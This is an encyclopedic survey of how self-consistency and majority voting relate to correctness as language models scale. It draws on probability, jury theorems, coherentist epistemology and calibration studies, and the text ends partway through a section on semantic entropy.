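# Self-consistency and correctness in language models as they scale

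## Kinds of self-consistency and what scaling changes

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It usually makes each choice partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Self-consistency is the degree to which a model's own answers, to one question or to several related ones, agree with each other. Larger models tend to be both more self-consistent and more accurate, so many people read agreement as a sign of truth, although a model can also repeat a mistake. Some software decides whether to accept a model's answer by counting how many repeated answers match, a practice that Ding (2026) set out to audit in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*

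Suppose someone asks a small model for the capital of Australia ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. The right answer is Canberra, and the tempting wrong one is Sydney, the largest city. The ten answers can come out in four ways:

| Outcome | The ten answers | Most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily right | Canberra 10 | Canberra |
| Steadily wrong | Sydney 10 | Sydney |
| Mixed, mostly right | Canberra 7, Sydney 2, Melbourne 1 | Canberra |
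| Mixed, mostly wrong | Sydney 6, Canberra 3, Melbourne 1 | Sydney |

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia. A reader who doesn't know the capital can tell that some answers are wrong if the model sometimes says Canberra and sometimes Sydney, but can't tell whether the model is right if all ten answers are the same.

Majority voting means sampling several answers and keeping the most frequent one, called the modal answer. Its inventors published the method in 2022 under the name "self-consistency", so papers with that word in the title are often about voting. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, voting removes occasional errors if Canberra is its most likely answer, but if Sydney is, more samples make the wrong result more certain. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this effect on hard science questions. The result of a vote also depends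 on how the wrong answers are distributed. With four Canberras, three Sydneys and three Melbournes, the vote is right even though most answers are wrong, but it would be wrong if all six errors were Sydney.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls the steadily wrong case a self-consistent error. To test for it, the researchers take the model's default answer, produced without randomness, and sample fifteen more at random. If the default answer is wrong and all sixteen answers mean the same thing, the error is self-consistent. Any other wrong default answer is an inconsistent error, even if fourteen of the fifteen samples repeat it.

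### Why one model gives different answers

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that the user or the operator chooses. The software then draws a token according to these probabilities, which is what "sampling" means. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1 the leading token has a probability of 63.7%. At 0.5 it has 86.9%, and at 2 only 45.3%, although the scores have not changed at all. Each chosen token joins the text from which the model computes its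 next scores, so one unlikely draw early on can send the whole answer down another path.

When an answer is one token long, temperature changes how often the most likely answer appears but not which answer is most likely. If a model favours Sydney at temperature 1, lowering the temperature brings it closer to answering Sydney ten times out of ten, which raises its self-consistency without making the answer any truer. Ding sampled at temperature 1.0 and Tan and colleagues at 0.5, so their rates of agreement are not directly comparable. In their survey *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) warn that high temperatures can exaggerate inconsistency by making a model produce tokens it would normally avoid.

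At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so most software simply takes the top-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. The output often still varies between runs, though in principle it should be identical. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature zero for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and about 9% for the open model llama3.1-8b. These percentages measure differences in text, and two different texts may well contain the same answer.

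The cause is that computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. Servers handle requests in batches, and the batch size changes that order. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, according to a Thinking Machines Lab analysis quoted by the blogger Willison (2025). *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a last-digit difference can change the chosen token when the top two scores are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that when a model samples at temperatures above zero, the same noise noticeably shifts token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly changes those near 0 or 1. A model with very concentrated probabilities will therefore look steady here too, even if the tokens it favors are wrong.

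### Six kinds of self-consistency

Repeating a question is only one test of self-consistency. Novikova and colleagues found no agreed definition of consistency in the literature, and some of the definitions in use contradict one another. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form, in which inputs that are related in some way should produce outputs that are related in a matching way. For example, two questions with the same meaning should get answers with the same meaning, and two statements that contradict each other should not both be labeled "true". Different choices of relation give different kinds of self-consistency.

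Agreement under repeated sampling means that a model gives the same answer each time it gets the identical question, such as "Canberra" for "What is the capital of Australia?" Paraphrase consistency means that the answer stays the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, for example as "Which city is Australia's capital?" *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures paraphrase consistency with greedy decoding, so that a changed answer can be attributed to the new wording rather than to random sampling.

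Cross-format consistency means that a model's answer stays the same when the layout, answer format, language or medium changes. For example, a model might write "Canberra" in reply to an open question and also pick it from a list of four cities. Testing for this can reveal a fault that repeated sampling misses. A model biased toward option B will keep choosing B and appear consistent until someone reorders the options.

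A model is logically consistent if its answers can all be true together. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) gives a simple example of failure, in which a model says yes to "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and no to the same question with a double negation added. Other tests use chains of inference. For example, a model that accepts that all cats are mammals and that all mammals are animals should also accept that all cats are animals.

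Round-trip consistency means recovering the original after transforming it and transforming it back. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) have a model describe a piece of code in plain language, then write new code from that description and the surrounding program. They run tests to check whether the new code does what the original did. Generator-evaluator consistency is agreement between the answers a model generates and its judgments of those answers. In the standard example, from *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15 in September 2023 and then marked "7+8=15" as false.

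In their pure form, these tests don't require anyone to know the right answer in advance, but this also lets a model pass them trivially. A judge that calls everything correct agrees with every author, so Li and colleagues sometimes ask the author for a deliberately wrong answer and sometimes shuffle the options shown to the judge. A model that copies the code into its "description" completes the round trip without describing anything. Pres and colleagues add that a model might avoid contradicting itself by never committing to enough. At least for questions with one right answer, failure is more informative than success, because two incompatible answers can't both be true, while two compatible answers may both be false.

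Some published consistency scores also depend on correctness. In Gu and Chen's "family consistency", a model is consistent on a family of five related questions only if it answers all five correctly.

### What "scaling" can mean

One model can be "bigger" or "better trained" than another in several senses. Scale, in the narrow sense, is model size together with training compute. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to set them, and it grows with both model size and the amount of training text. Post-training is any training after the model has learned to predict text, such as practice on examples of instructions and good replies, or reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. Reasoning length is how much text the model writes to work through a problem before it answers. In some models,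 the user can turn this reasoning on or off without changing the parameters.

A new commercial model usually differs from its predecessor in all of these at once, so if its answers are steadier, we can't tell which change was responsible. Two studies partly avoid this problem by testing Qwen3, a family of open models that can run with or without reasoning. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, in both modes. Larger size and reasoning were each associated with higher accuracy and with fewer answers that changed under rewording. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two of the sizes, drew eight answers per problem, and examined only the wrong ones. The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, but two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match. The wrong answers matched more often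 in all ten comparisons of a model with and without reasoning.

Both results indicate that reasoning makes models more consistent. This seems desirable in the paraphrase experiment, but among wrong answers it means that a model that makes a mistake is more likely to repeat the same one.

The effect of post-training is harder to isolate because post-training can't be turned off in a finished model. Ding suggests that it may concentrate a model's probability on a single answer faster than it makes that answer correct. This is plausible, but Ding's experiment did not test it.

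### Four quantities that the debate merges

Claims that "consistency tracks correctness" can refer to at least four different measurements.

The simplest kind of self-consistency is how often a model's answers to the same question agree. Measuring it requires no answer key, and on its own it doesn't show whether the answers are correct.

Another question is whether more consistent models are also more accurate. A strong correlation would not be surprising, because size and better training can raise both. It would help someone choose between models, but not decide which of the chosen model's answers to believe.

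Whether agreement indicates correctness can be tested within one model by checking whether its answers are right more often when its samples agree than when the samples differ. A summary measure is the predictive value of agreement, the share of fully agreeing answer sets that are correct.

The last measurement is the share of errors that the model repeats every time, which is what matters to anyone hoping to catch mistakes by asking again.

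Each of the four can change independently of the others. Lowering the temperature raises self-agreement but may not change accuracy. Models with equal accuracy can also differ widely in consistency. In Gu and Chen's tests, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly, but the larger model got every version right in 86.6% of the question families and the smaller one in 60.3%. On graduate-level science questions, Ding found that gpt-4.1 agreed with itself more than gpt-4.1-mini did but was no more accurate, and its agreement was more weakly linked to correctness.

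The predictive value of agreement and the repeated share of errors are the pair most easily confused, and both can be high at once. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes tests in which leading models answered each question from the American law-school admission exam five times. On a set of 77 questions, GPT-5's majority answer was right 97.4% of the time and its five answers were identical equally often, so nearly all of its unanimous answers must have been correct. But the leading models' few errors appeared in all five samples. Unanimity was a good reason to trust an answer, even though asking again barely helped to find the wrong ones. A numerical example in the theory of agreement shows how this happens.

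### Two readings of rising consistency

On one reading, consistency rises because models are converging on facts. A question such as the capital of Australia has one right answer and many wrong ones, and facts do not contradict each other. A model that had learned them would give the same answer in any wording or language and would not contradict itself, even if no one had trained it to be consistent. Pres and colleagues accept that ordinary training at scale may produce consistency across questions in this way if the world behind the data is regular enough, the model is flexible enough and the training text is broad enough, but they doubt that the available text will suffice. A milder version of the idea motivates much practical work. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) is based on the intuition that making a model's authoring and judging agree will also make it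 more accurate.

A competing explanation is that models are settling on fixed answers, whether true or false. Models are trained to predict text, and if much of that text repeats a misconception, a better predictor may reproduce it more reliably. Ding lists other ways a model can settle on a fixed answer, including relying on a memorised rule of thumb and preferring one position in a list of options. The data of Tan and colleagues fit this explanation fairly well, because inconsistent errors became much rarer in larger models while self-consistent errors held steady or increased slightly.

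Both readings could hold, for different questions. A model could converge on the truth where its training text is plentiful and sound, and settle into consistent errors elsewhere. Both readings predict rising self-agreement and are compatible with rising accuracy, so neither trend can show which is right. They differ on the questions that a model still gets wrong, but the percentage of those errors that are repeated can mislead. If a model goes from 100 errors, 20 of them repeated, to 40 errors, 20 of them repeated, the repeated share rises from a fifth to a half even though the number of repeated errors stays the same.

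## When agreement is evidence of truth

If a model names both Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia, at least one answer is wrong, and this puts a limit on accuracy that anyone can calculate without an answer key. Suppose a model answers several rewordings of one question, the question has a single right answer, and the rewordings all mean the same thing. All the correct replies are then the same reply, and the model can't give that reply more often than it gives its most frequent one. So

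$$\text{accuracy over the rewordings} \le \text{share of the modal answer}$$

If a model gives different answers to rewordings of a question with one correct answer, some of them must be wrong, but agreement alone doesn't prove that the answers are right. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia in ten different wordings. If it answers Sydney six times, Canberra three times and Melbourne once, at most 60% of the answers can be right, and in fact 30% are. If it answers Sydney all ten times, the upper limit is 100%, but none of the answers are right.

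A model's consistency on yes-or-no questions is a poor guide to its accuracy. Suppose we ask a model whether a statement is true and then whether it is false. If the two answers contradict each other, exactly one is right. Otherwise, both are right or both are wrong. A model that contradicts itself on 20% of such pairs could therefore have an accuracy anywhere from 10% to 90%.

The limit doesn't apply to questions with several right answers, such as "Name a city in Australia", or to rewordings that change the meaning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, the philosopher Erik Olsson points out a similar asymmetry in human thinking, where signs of incoherence are often a good reason to reconsider our beliefs, even if coherence doesn't guarantee their truth.

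Accuracy also forces some consistency. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *a*, two independent samples are both right, and therefore match, with probability *a*². A model with an average accuracy of 90% must then match itself on at least 81% of pairs of samples. Part of the rise in self-consistency in larger models therefore follows from their higher accuracy, whether or not their mistakes also become more consistent.

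### Condorcet's theorem for repeated samples

The best-known argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose that voters choose between two options, and that each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of being right. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority's chance of being right then rises towards 100% as the (odd) number of voters grows. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Dietrich and Spiekermann compare the votes to tosses of one coin biased towards the truth.

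Repeated samples from a model can take the place of the voters. For *m* samples, the chance of a correct majority is

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{m-k}$$

With three samples and *p* = 0.6, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, which makes 64.8%. Larger votes go further in the same direction, and the direction reverses if *p* is below one half:

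| Chance that one sample is right | 3 samples | 15 samples | 101 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 79% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 21% | 2% |

The right answer can win without a majority if the wrong votes are split among different answers, as in the earlier vote among three cities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time.

Voting over more samples does not always improve accuracy, as the second row of the table shows, though the *Guide* also lists steady improvement as a property of voting. For each problem, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* compares the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample. For small models on hard science problems, the vote had lower expected accuracy more often than not.

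### Two sources of a majority's error

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide the error of a majority vote exactly into two parts. They study voting because some systems train a model on its own majority answers (several training runs in their experiments collapsed), but the mathematics applies to any vote between two possible answers with an odd number of samples *m*, drawn independently from the same distribution.

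Let *ρ* be the chance that one sample answers a given question correctly. With unlimited samples, the vote would settle on whichever answer the model gives more often. The population-majority bias, *B*, is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The finite-rollout variation, *V*, is the chance that a vote among only *m* samples comes out differently from the unlimited one ("rollout" is a technical word for one sampled response). The chance *U* that the vote is wrong is then

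$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V) = B + (1-2B)\,V$$

If the model favours the right answer, *B* is 0 and the vote fails only through an unlucky draw, so *U* = *V*. If it favours the wrong answer, *B* is 1 and *U* = 1 − *V*, which means that only a lucky draw can make the vote right. An upper bound on *V* shows how fast luck drops out of the result:

$$V \le \exp\!\left(-2m\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

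The bound is loose for small votes. With *ρ* = 0.6 and 15 samples, it guarantees only that *V* is below about 74%, while the true value is 21%. But the bound shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, and with 501 samples it is below 1 in 20,000. *B* doesn't depend on *m*, so taking more samples removes the variation but not the bias.

Take a test on which a model has a 60% chance of being right on 70% of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest. A single sample is wrong 46% of the time. A vote of 15 is wrong about 39% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 31%. No number of samples will bring the error below 30%, the share of questions on which the model favours the wrong answer. Only a change to the model or to its input can lower that share. (Statisticians split error into bias and variance in a similar way, and the measure called error-incoherence builds on their split.)

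With three or more possible answers, the equation is no longer exact, because a vote can change from one wrong answer to another. Extra samples still push the vote towards the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct.

Wang and colleagues conclude that it is generally impossible to detect the bias from the samples without outside information, since a wrong answer with a large majority looks just like a right one. If 95% of samples agree, a repeat vote would very probably give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. Substitutes for outside information that take little computation have done poorly in experiments. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports that neither agreement among a few samples nor token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, identified the problems worth voting on. Althoubi tried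 seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none beat plain majority voting after statistical correction for the number of comparisons. Weighting almost never changed the winning answer, and when it did, the new answer was right 56.3% of the time.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites an argument that changing the input slightly between samples to break up a wrong majority doesn't raise the ceiling on voting accuracy, because the errors stay just as correlated.

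### An example with 1,000 questions

This comparison uses invented numbers for a small model and a large model that each answer 1,000 questions several times. An error is scattered if the model doesn't repeat it in every sample.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every sample | 300 | 700 |
| Right, but some samples differ | 200 | 100 |
| Repeated errors | 100 | 100 |
| Scattered errors | 400 | 100 |
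| Accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Questions with full agreement | 40% | 80% |
| Predictive value of agreement | 75% | 87.5% |
| Repeated share of errors | 20% | 50% |

The small model agrees fully with itself on 400 questions and is right on 300 of them, so the predictive value of agreement is 75%. The large model agrees fully with itself on 800 and is right on 700, which gives 87.5%. A user who accepts only unanimous answers therefore does better with the large model. But each model is unanimous and wrong on 100 questions, and asking again will not reveal these errors, which make up half of the large model's total and a fifth of the small model's.

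Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows where the higher predictive value comes from:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly agreement indicates that an answer is right. In the small model, 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones are unanimous, so agreement triples the odds that an answer is right, from 1:1 to 3:1. In the large model the shares are 87.5% and 50%, so agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.75, from 4:1 to 7:1. The large model's unanimous answers are more likely to be right because its answers are more likely to be right in general, even though its agreement is weaker evidence.

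Predictive value depends only on the ratio of steadily right answers to repeated errors, so it falls whenever repeated errors grow by a larger factor than steadily right answers. Suppose the large model instead has 600 steadily right answers, 50 unsteadily right ones, 300 repeated errors and 50 scattered ones. It is still more accurate than the small model, at 65%, and it agrees with itself on 90% of the questions, but the predictive value of its agreement falls from 75% to 66.7%. A user now learns almost nothing from agreement, since 65% of all the model's answers are right anyway. Anyone who tracked only accuracy and self-consistency would see both improve and miss the fall in predictive value.

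Althoubi's experiments show a pattern somewhat like that of the first large model. With reasoning on, wrong answers matched each other more closely, which should hurt voting on problems where the spread of answers decides the result, but reasoning also shrank that set of problems by a factor of 2.7. Going from one sample to eight appeared to add about three times as much accuracy without reasoning as with it. Althoubi doesn't claim to have measured a penalty from concentrated errors. A test designed to find one gave a result in the expected direction, but it was not statistically conclusive (p = 0.10).

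### What philosophers say about agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether agreement can justify belief. In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis considered "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". He argued, in a passage that Olsson quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a false witness could tell any of a very large number of stories. Two false witnesses would rarely tell the same one, so matching stories are probably true.

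Suppose a burglary has 100 equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names John, the chance that he did it rises from 1% to 20%. If two witnesses name him, it is 86%, and if three do, it is over 99%, even though each witness is usually wrong.

The result depends heavily on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose the witnesses still name the culprit 20% of the time but otherwise always blame James, who looks suspicious. If two witnesses name James, the chance that he is guilty rises only from 1% to about 1.6%, even though they never spoke to each other. A model that mistakes Sydney for Australia's capital resembles these witnesses because its errors go to one tempting answer, whereas Lewis assumed a great many equally likely wrong answers.

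Lewis also held that each witness needs at least a little initial credibility. Laurence BonJour, then a leading defender of coherentism, disagreed in 1985. Coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together and don't need a foundation of beliefs that are credible on their own. BonJour argued that with enough agreement among independent witnesses, truth is the only available explanation, even if no single report is credible on its own.

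Within ordinary probability theory, Lewis was right. Call the claim *A* and the two reports *E*₁ and *E*₂. If *E*₁ alone has no effect on the probability of *A*, the witness must be equally likely to make the report whether *A* is true or false, and the same goes for *E*₂. If the reports are also independent once we know whether *A* is true, the chance of getting both is the chance of one times the chance of the other, and this product is again the same in both cases. So

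$$P(A \mid E_1, E_2) = P(A)$$

and the agreement is worthless. Michael Huemer published the first argument of this kind in 1997, and Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth*, extended it to witnesses who report different but related facts. Coherence can amplify credibility but can't create it.

Huemer later decided that this had not refuted coherentism. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism*, Huemer's summary of a 2011 article, replaces the independence condition with a weaker one. Given that the first witness has asserted *A*, the second must be more likely to assert it if *A* is true than if *A* is false. Two individually worthless reports can then support *A* together. Oddly, two witnesses who both fail to assert *A* then also make it more likely, so Huemer redefined "individually worthless" as having no effect when the other witness doesn't agree. Duddy (2013),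 in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, found that the original proof also doesn't cover witnesses who agree on incidental details. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* accepts that witnesses need individual credibility but denies that this breaks the link between coherentist justification and truth.

#### Is a more coherent story more likely to be true?

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised a separate objection in 1994. In their example, which Olsson retells, a detective has strong evidence that Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. The detective's beliefs now fit together much better, but they include one more that could be false, so the probability that all of them are true has gone down. Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*,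 accepted the proof but defended coherentism.

The usual reply is that the comparison leaves out the detective's good reasons for believing that the twin existed. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed that once the calculation includes such reasons, a larger and more coherent set of claims can also be the more probable one. The arithmetic still matters for long answers from a model, because ten compatible claims, each independently 95% likely to be true, have only about a 60% chance of all being true.

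Even when all the evidence is counted, no measure of coherence always ranks the more probable set of claims higher. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, compare two sets of three claims, with each claim reported by a different independent witness. Before anyone reports, the chances that none, one, two or all three claims are false are 5%, 30%, 10% and 55% for the first set, and 5%, 20%, 70% and 5% for the second. They rate the witnesses' reliability from 0 (worthless) to 1 (never reports a falsehood). If the witnesses are rated 0.9, then after they report, the chance that all three claims are true is 61% for the first set and 65% for the second. If they are rated 0.5, it is 17% for the first set and 15% for the second. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, there is a level of reliability at which that set is less likely to be true.

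Olsson's 2005 impossibility theorem requires only two witnesses who make the same report. For any coherence measure that doesn't give all such pairs the same score, Olsson can choose how likely the witnesses are to be reliable so that the pair with the higher score is less likely to be right.

Huemer also questions the premises of these two theorems. In both, coherence depends only on what the reports assert, so one witness who asserts *A* twice counts the same as two witnesses who each assert it once. He thinks a fair comparison should also hold fixed how likely each claim was beforehand, which blocks the proof. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olsson warns that adding such conditions could make coherence a sign of truth by definition.

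The theorems rule out a law that the more coherent set is always the more probable one, but they leave room for a tendency. Olsson mentions computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent set was also more probable in most cases, for almost all the established measures of coherence. How often agreement goes with truth in language models is therefore an empirical question.

### Are samples from one model independent witnesses?

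Lewis's argument needs witnesses who are somewhat credible and independent of each other. For a fixed model and question, samples from a language model are independent draws, because each one starts afresh and can't see the others. This is why the mathematics of Wang and colleagues applies. But Lewis's argument requires the samples to be independent once we know the truth, and they usually aren't. If a model answers Sydney once, we learn that it tends to say Sydney, so we should expect that answer again even if we already know the right one.

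In the 1,000-question example, the large model is wrong in all eight samples on one question in ten. If each sample independently had a 20% chance of being wrong, this would happen on only about one question in 400,000.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, analyse a human version of the problem. In their model, jurors are independent given the evidence, but not given the facts of the case. If we knew that a defendant was guilty and that ten jurors had voted to acquit, we would infer that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. The chance of a correct majority cannot exceed the chance that the evidence points to the right verdict, however many jurors there are. If the evidence does so in 90% of cases and each juror reads it correctly 60% of the time, fifteen jurors reach the right verdict about 73% of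 the time, and adding more jurors brings that figure closer to 90%.

For a language model, the trained parameters and the wording of the question serve as the shared evidence. More samples give a better estimate of what the model tends to answer, but they add no new information about Australia.

A related difficulty is that a sample's credibility depends on the question. Over many questions, a single answer from a good model is evidence of the truth, but where the model favours a wrong answer, a sample is more likely to give that answer than the right one. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe this as a general tension in jury theorems. Votes are independent if we take one question at a time and hold fixed everything that influences the voters, but on some questions the voters are then worse than chance. When we average over questions, the voters are better than chance, but their votes are no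 longer independent. Condorcet's theorem requires voters who are both independent and better than chance, and one model's samples rarely meet both conditions at once.

Huemer's weaker condition fits language models better. If the model's first answer is one witness and the event that all later samples repeat it is the other, the condition requires right answers to be repeated more often than wrong ones. The small model in the example meets it easily, at 60% against 20%, the large model by a smaller margin, at 87.5% against 50%, and the version with 300 repeated errors only barely, at about 92% against 86%. Lowering the temperature pushes both figures towards 100%. Once they are equal, the samples amount to a single witness repeating one statement, and Huemer agrees with Bovens and Hartmann that this adds nothing to hearing it once. A different model can serve as a second witness, but only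 to the extent that the two models don't share the same errors.

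## How well repeated agreement predicts a correct answer

In nearly every experiment, models repeat correct answers more often than wrong ones on average across many questions, so repeated agreement is some evidence that an answer is correct. But the size of this difference varies widely, and the most consistent models don't always show the largest difference.

### Majority voting over chains of reasoning

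The best-known use of the link between agreement and correctness is majority voting. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering. They sampled 40 of these chains per question and took the most common final answer. In one example, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. The greedy output from Google's PaLM model was 40 miles because it didn't subtract the last 15. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25 miles, through different reasoning.

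The researchers expected correct chains to end at the same number more often than faulty ones, which can go wrong in many ways. This is C. I. Lewis's argument about false witnesses, applied to arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it held up well:

| Model | Accuracy of the greedy answer | Accuracy of a 40-sample vote |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1% | 7.3% |
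| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

The share of samples that gave the most common answer also correlated strongly with accuracy on these problems, so Wang and colleagues suggested treating low agreement as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

Today's strongest models gain very little from voting because their samples rarely differ, whereas in 2022 the stronger models gained the most. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* includes a run on 1,037 older exam questions, where leading models gave five identical answers 89–95% of the time. Voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made none wrong. Small models were unanimous on only 35–45% of the questions. They gained 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points from voting, but it changed many answers in both directions. For one model with 7 billion parameters,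 the vote corrected 98 answers and made 58 wrong. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that modern models' gains level off early as samples are added, and that accuracy sometimes falls at high sample counts.

Researchers have tried to refine the majority vote. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) lists methods that stop sampling once the answers agree, or that give confident answers more weight, though that kind of weighting didn't help in Althoubi's tests. Other methods overrule the vote with further reasoning, an executed program or a second model. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts the wrong answers that such methods correct separately from the right answers they make wrong, since overall accuracy shows only the difference between the two counts.

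For small models, plain voting over repeated samples is still hard to improve on. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared it with seven methods that use the extra computation differently, such as by having the model criticise and revise its own work. In 28 comparisons with equal computation, none of them did better than voting, and six did significantly worse.

### How often an answer comes up, and how often it is right

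Voting over repeated samples picks an answer, but deciding how far to trust that answer requires calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. About 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right. An answer's frequency in the samples can serve as the confidence.

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They asked each model every question 100 times at temperature 1, took the most frequent answer and plotted its frequency against its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model, and for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, accuracy roughly equalled frequency. o1-preview and GPT-4o were better calibrated than their smaller versions,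 o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini.

Differences in accuracy may explain part of that size effect. GPT-4o-mini got 8.6% of the questions right and GPT-4o 38.2%, and a model that is nearly always wrong can look calibrated only if it rarely repeats an answer when asked the same question again. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, which probably lowers those models' accuracy at any given answer frequency.

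Newer work extends the test to models of 2025 and 2026. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers per question on SimpleQA and three other sets, in more than 650 experiments with models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Their base models, which had learned only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the smallest were about as well calibrated as the largest. This is good news for anyone who reads agreement as truth. If frequency matches accuracy at every size, a larger base model repeats itself more only to the extent that it is right more often. (The models in OpenAI's test had all been through post-training, which changes the picture.)

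Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, correct a bias in tests of how well repeated agreement predicts a correct answer. Choosing the most common answer and measuring its frequency on the same samples inflates the frequency, because the answer may lead partly by luck. If a model is evenly split between two answers, for example, the leading answer will get an average of 62% of the votes in ten samples and 54% in 100, though its true share is 50%. The researchers therefore chose the answer on one batch of samples and measured its frequency on another. They tested this method on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral models with three sets of difficult open questions. In most pairings of model and question set, frequency in the second batch was better calibrated than the confidence the model stated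 in words.

In a smaller experiment, Jacomy and Borra (2024, *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*) asked language models for the birth dates of 128 people, wording each question in 32 slightly different ways and turning randomness off as far as possible. GPT-4 gave the right date in 54.4% of its answers. When all 32 answers about a person agreed, it was right 90.8% of the time. But Falcon-7B, a small open model, gave 32 matching answers for 20 people and was right about only one of them.

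The fame of the people asked about probably explains much of GPT-4's result. Across the models, consistency had a correlation of 0.72 with views of a person's Wikipedia page. Famous people's birth dates presumably appear many times in training text, which would make a model's answers about them more consistent and more accurate.

### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers works for dates and numbers but not for sentences, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published a solution in *Nature*. Their method samples ten answers to a question and asks a second language model, for pairs of answers, whether each one implies the other. If both implications hold, the two answers go into the same group. The method then measures how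 widely the answers spread over the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

In the simplest version, *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of the samples in group *c*. (The main version also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, and performs about equally well.) If seven answers mean Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne, then

$$SE = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

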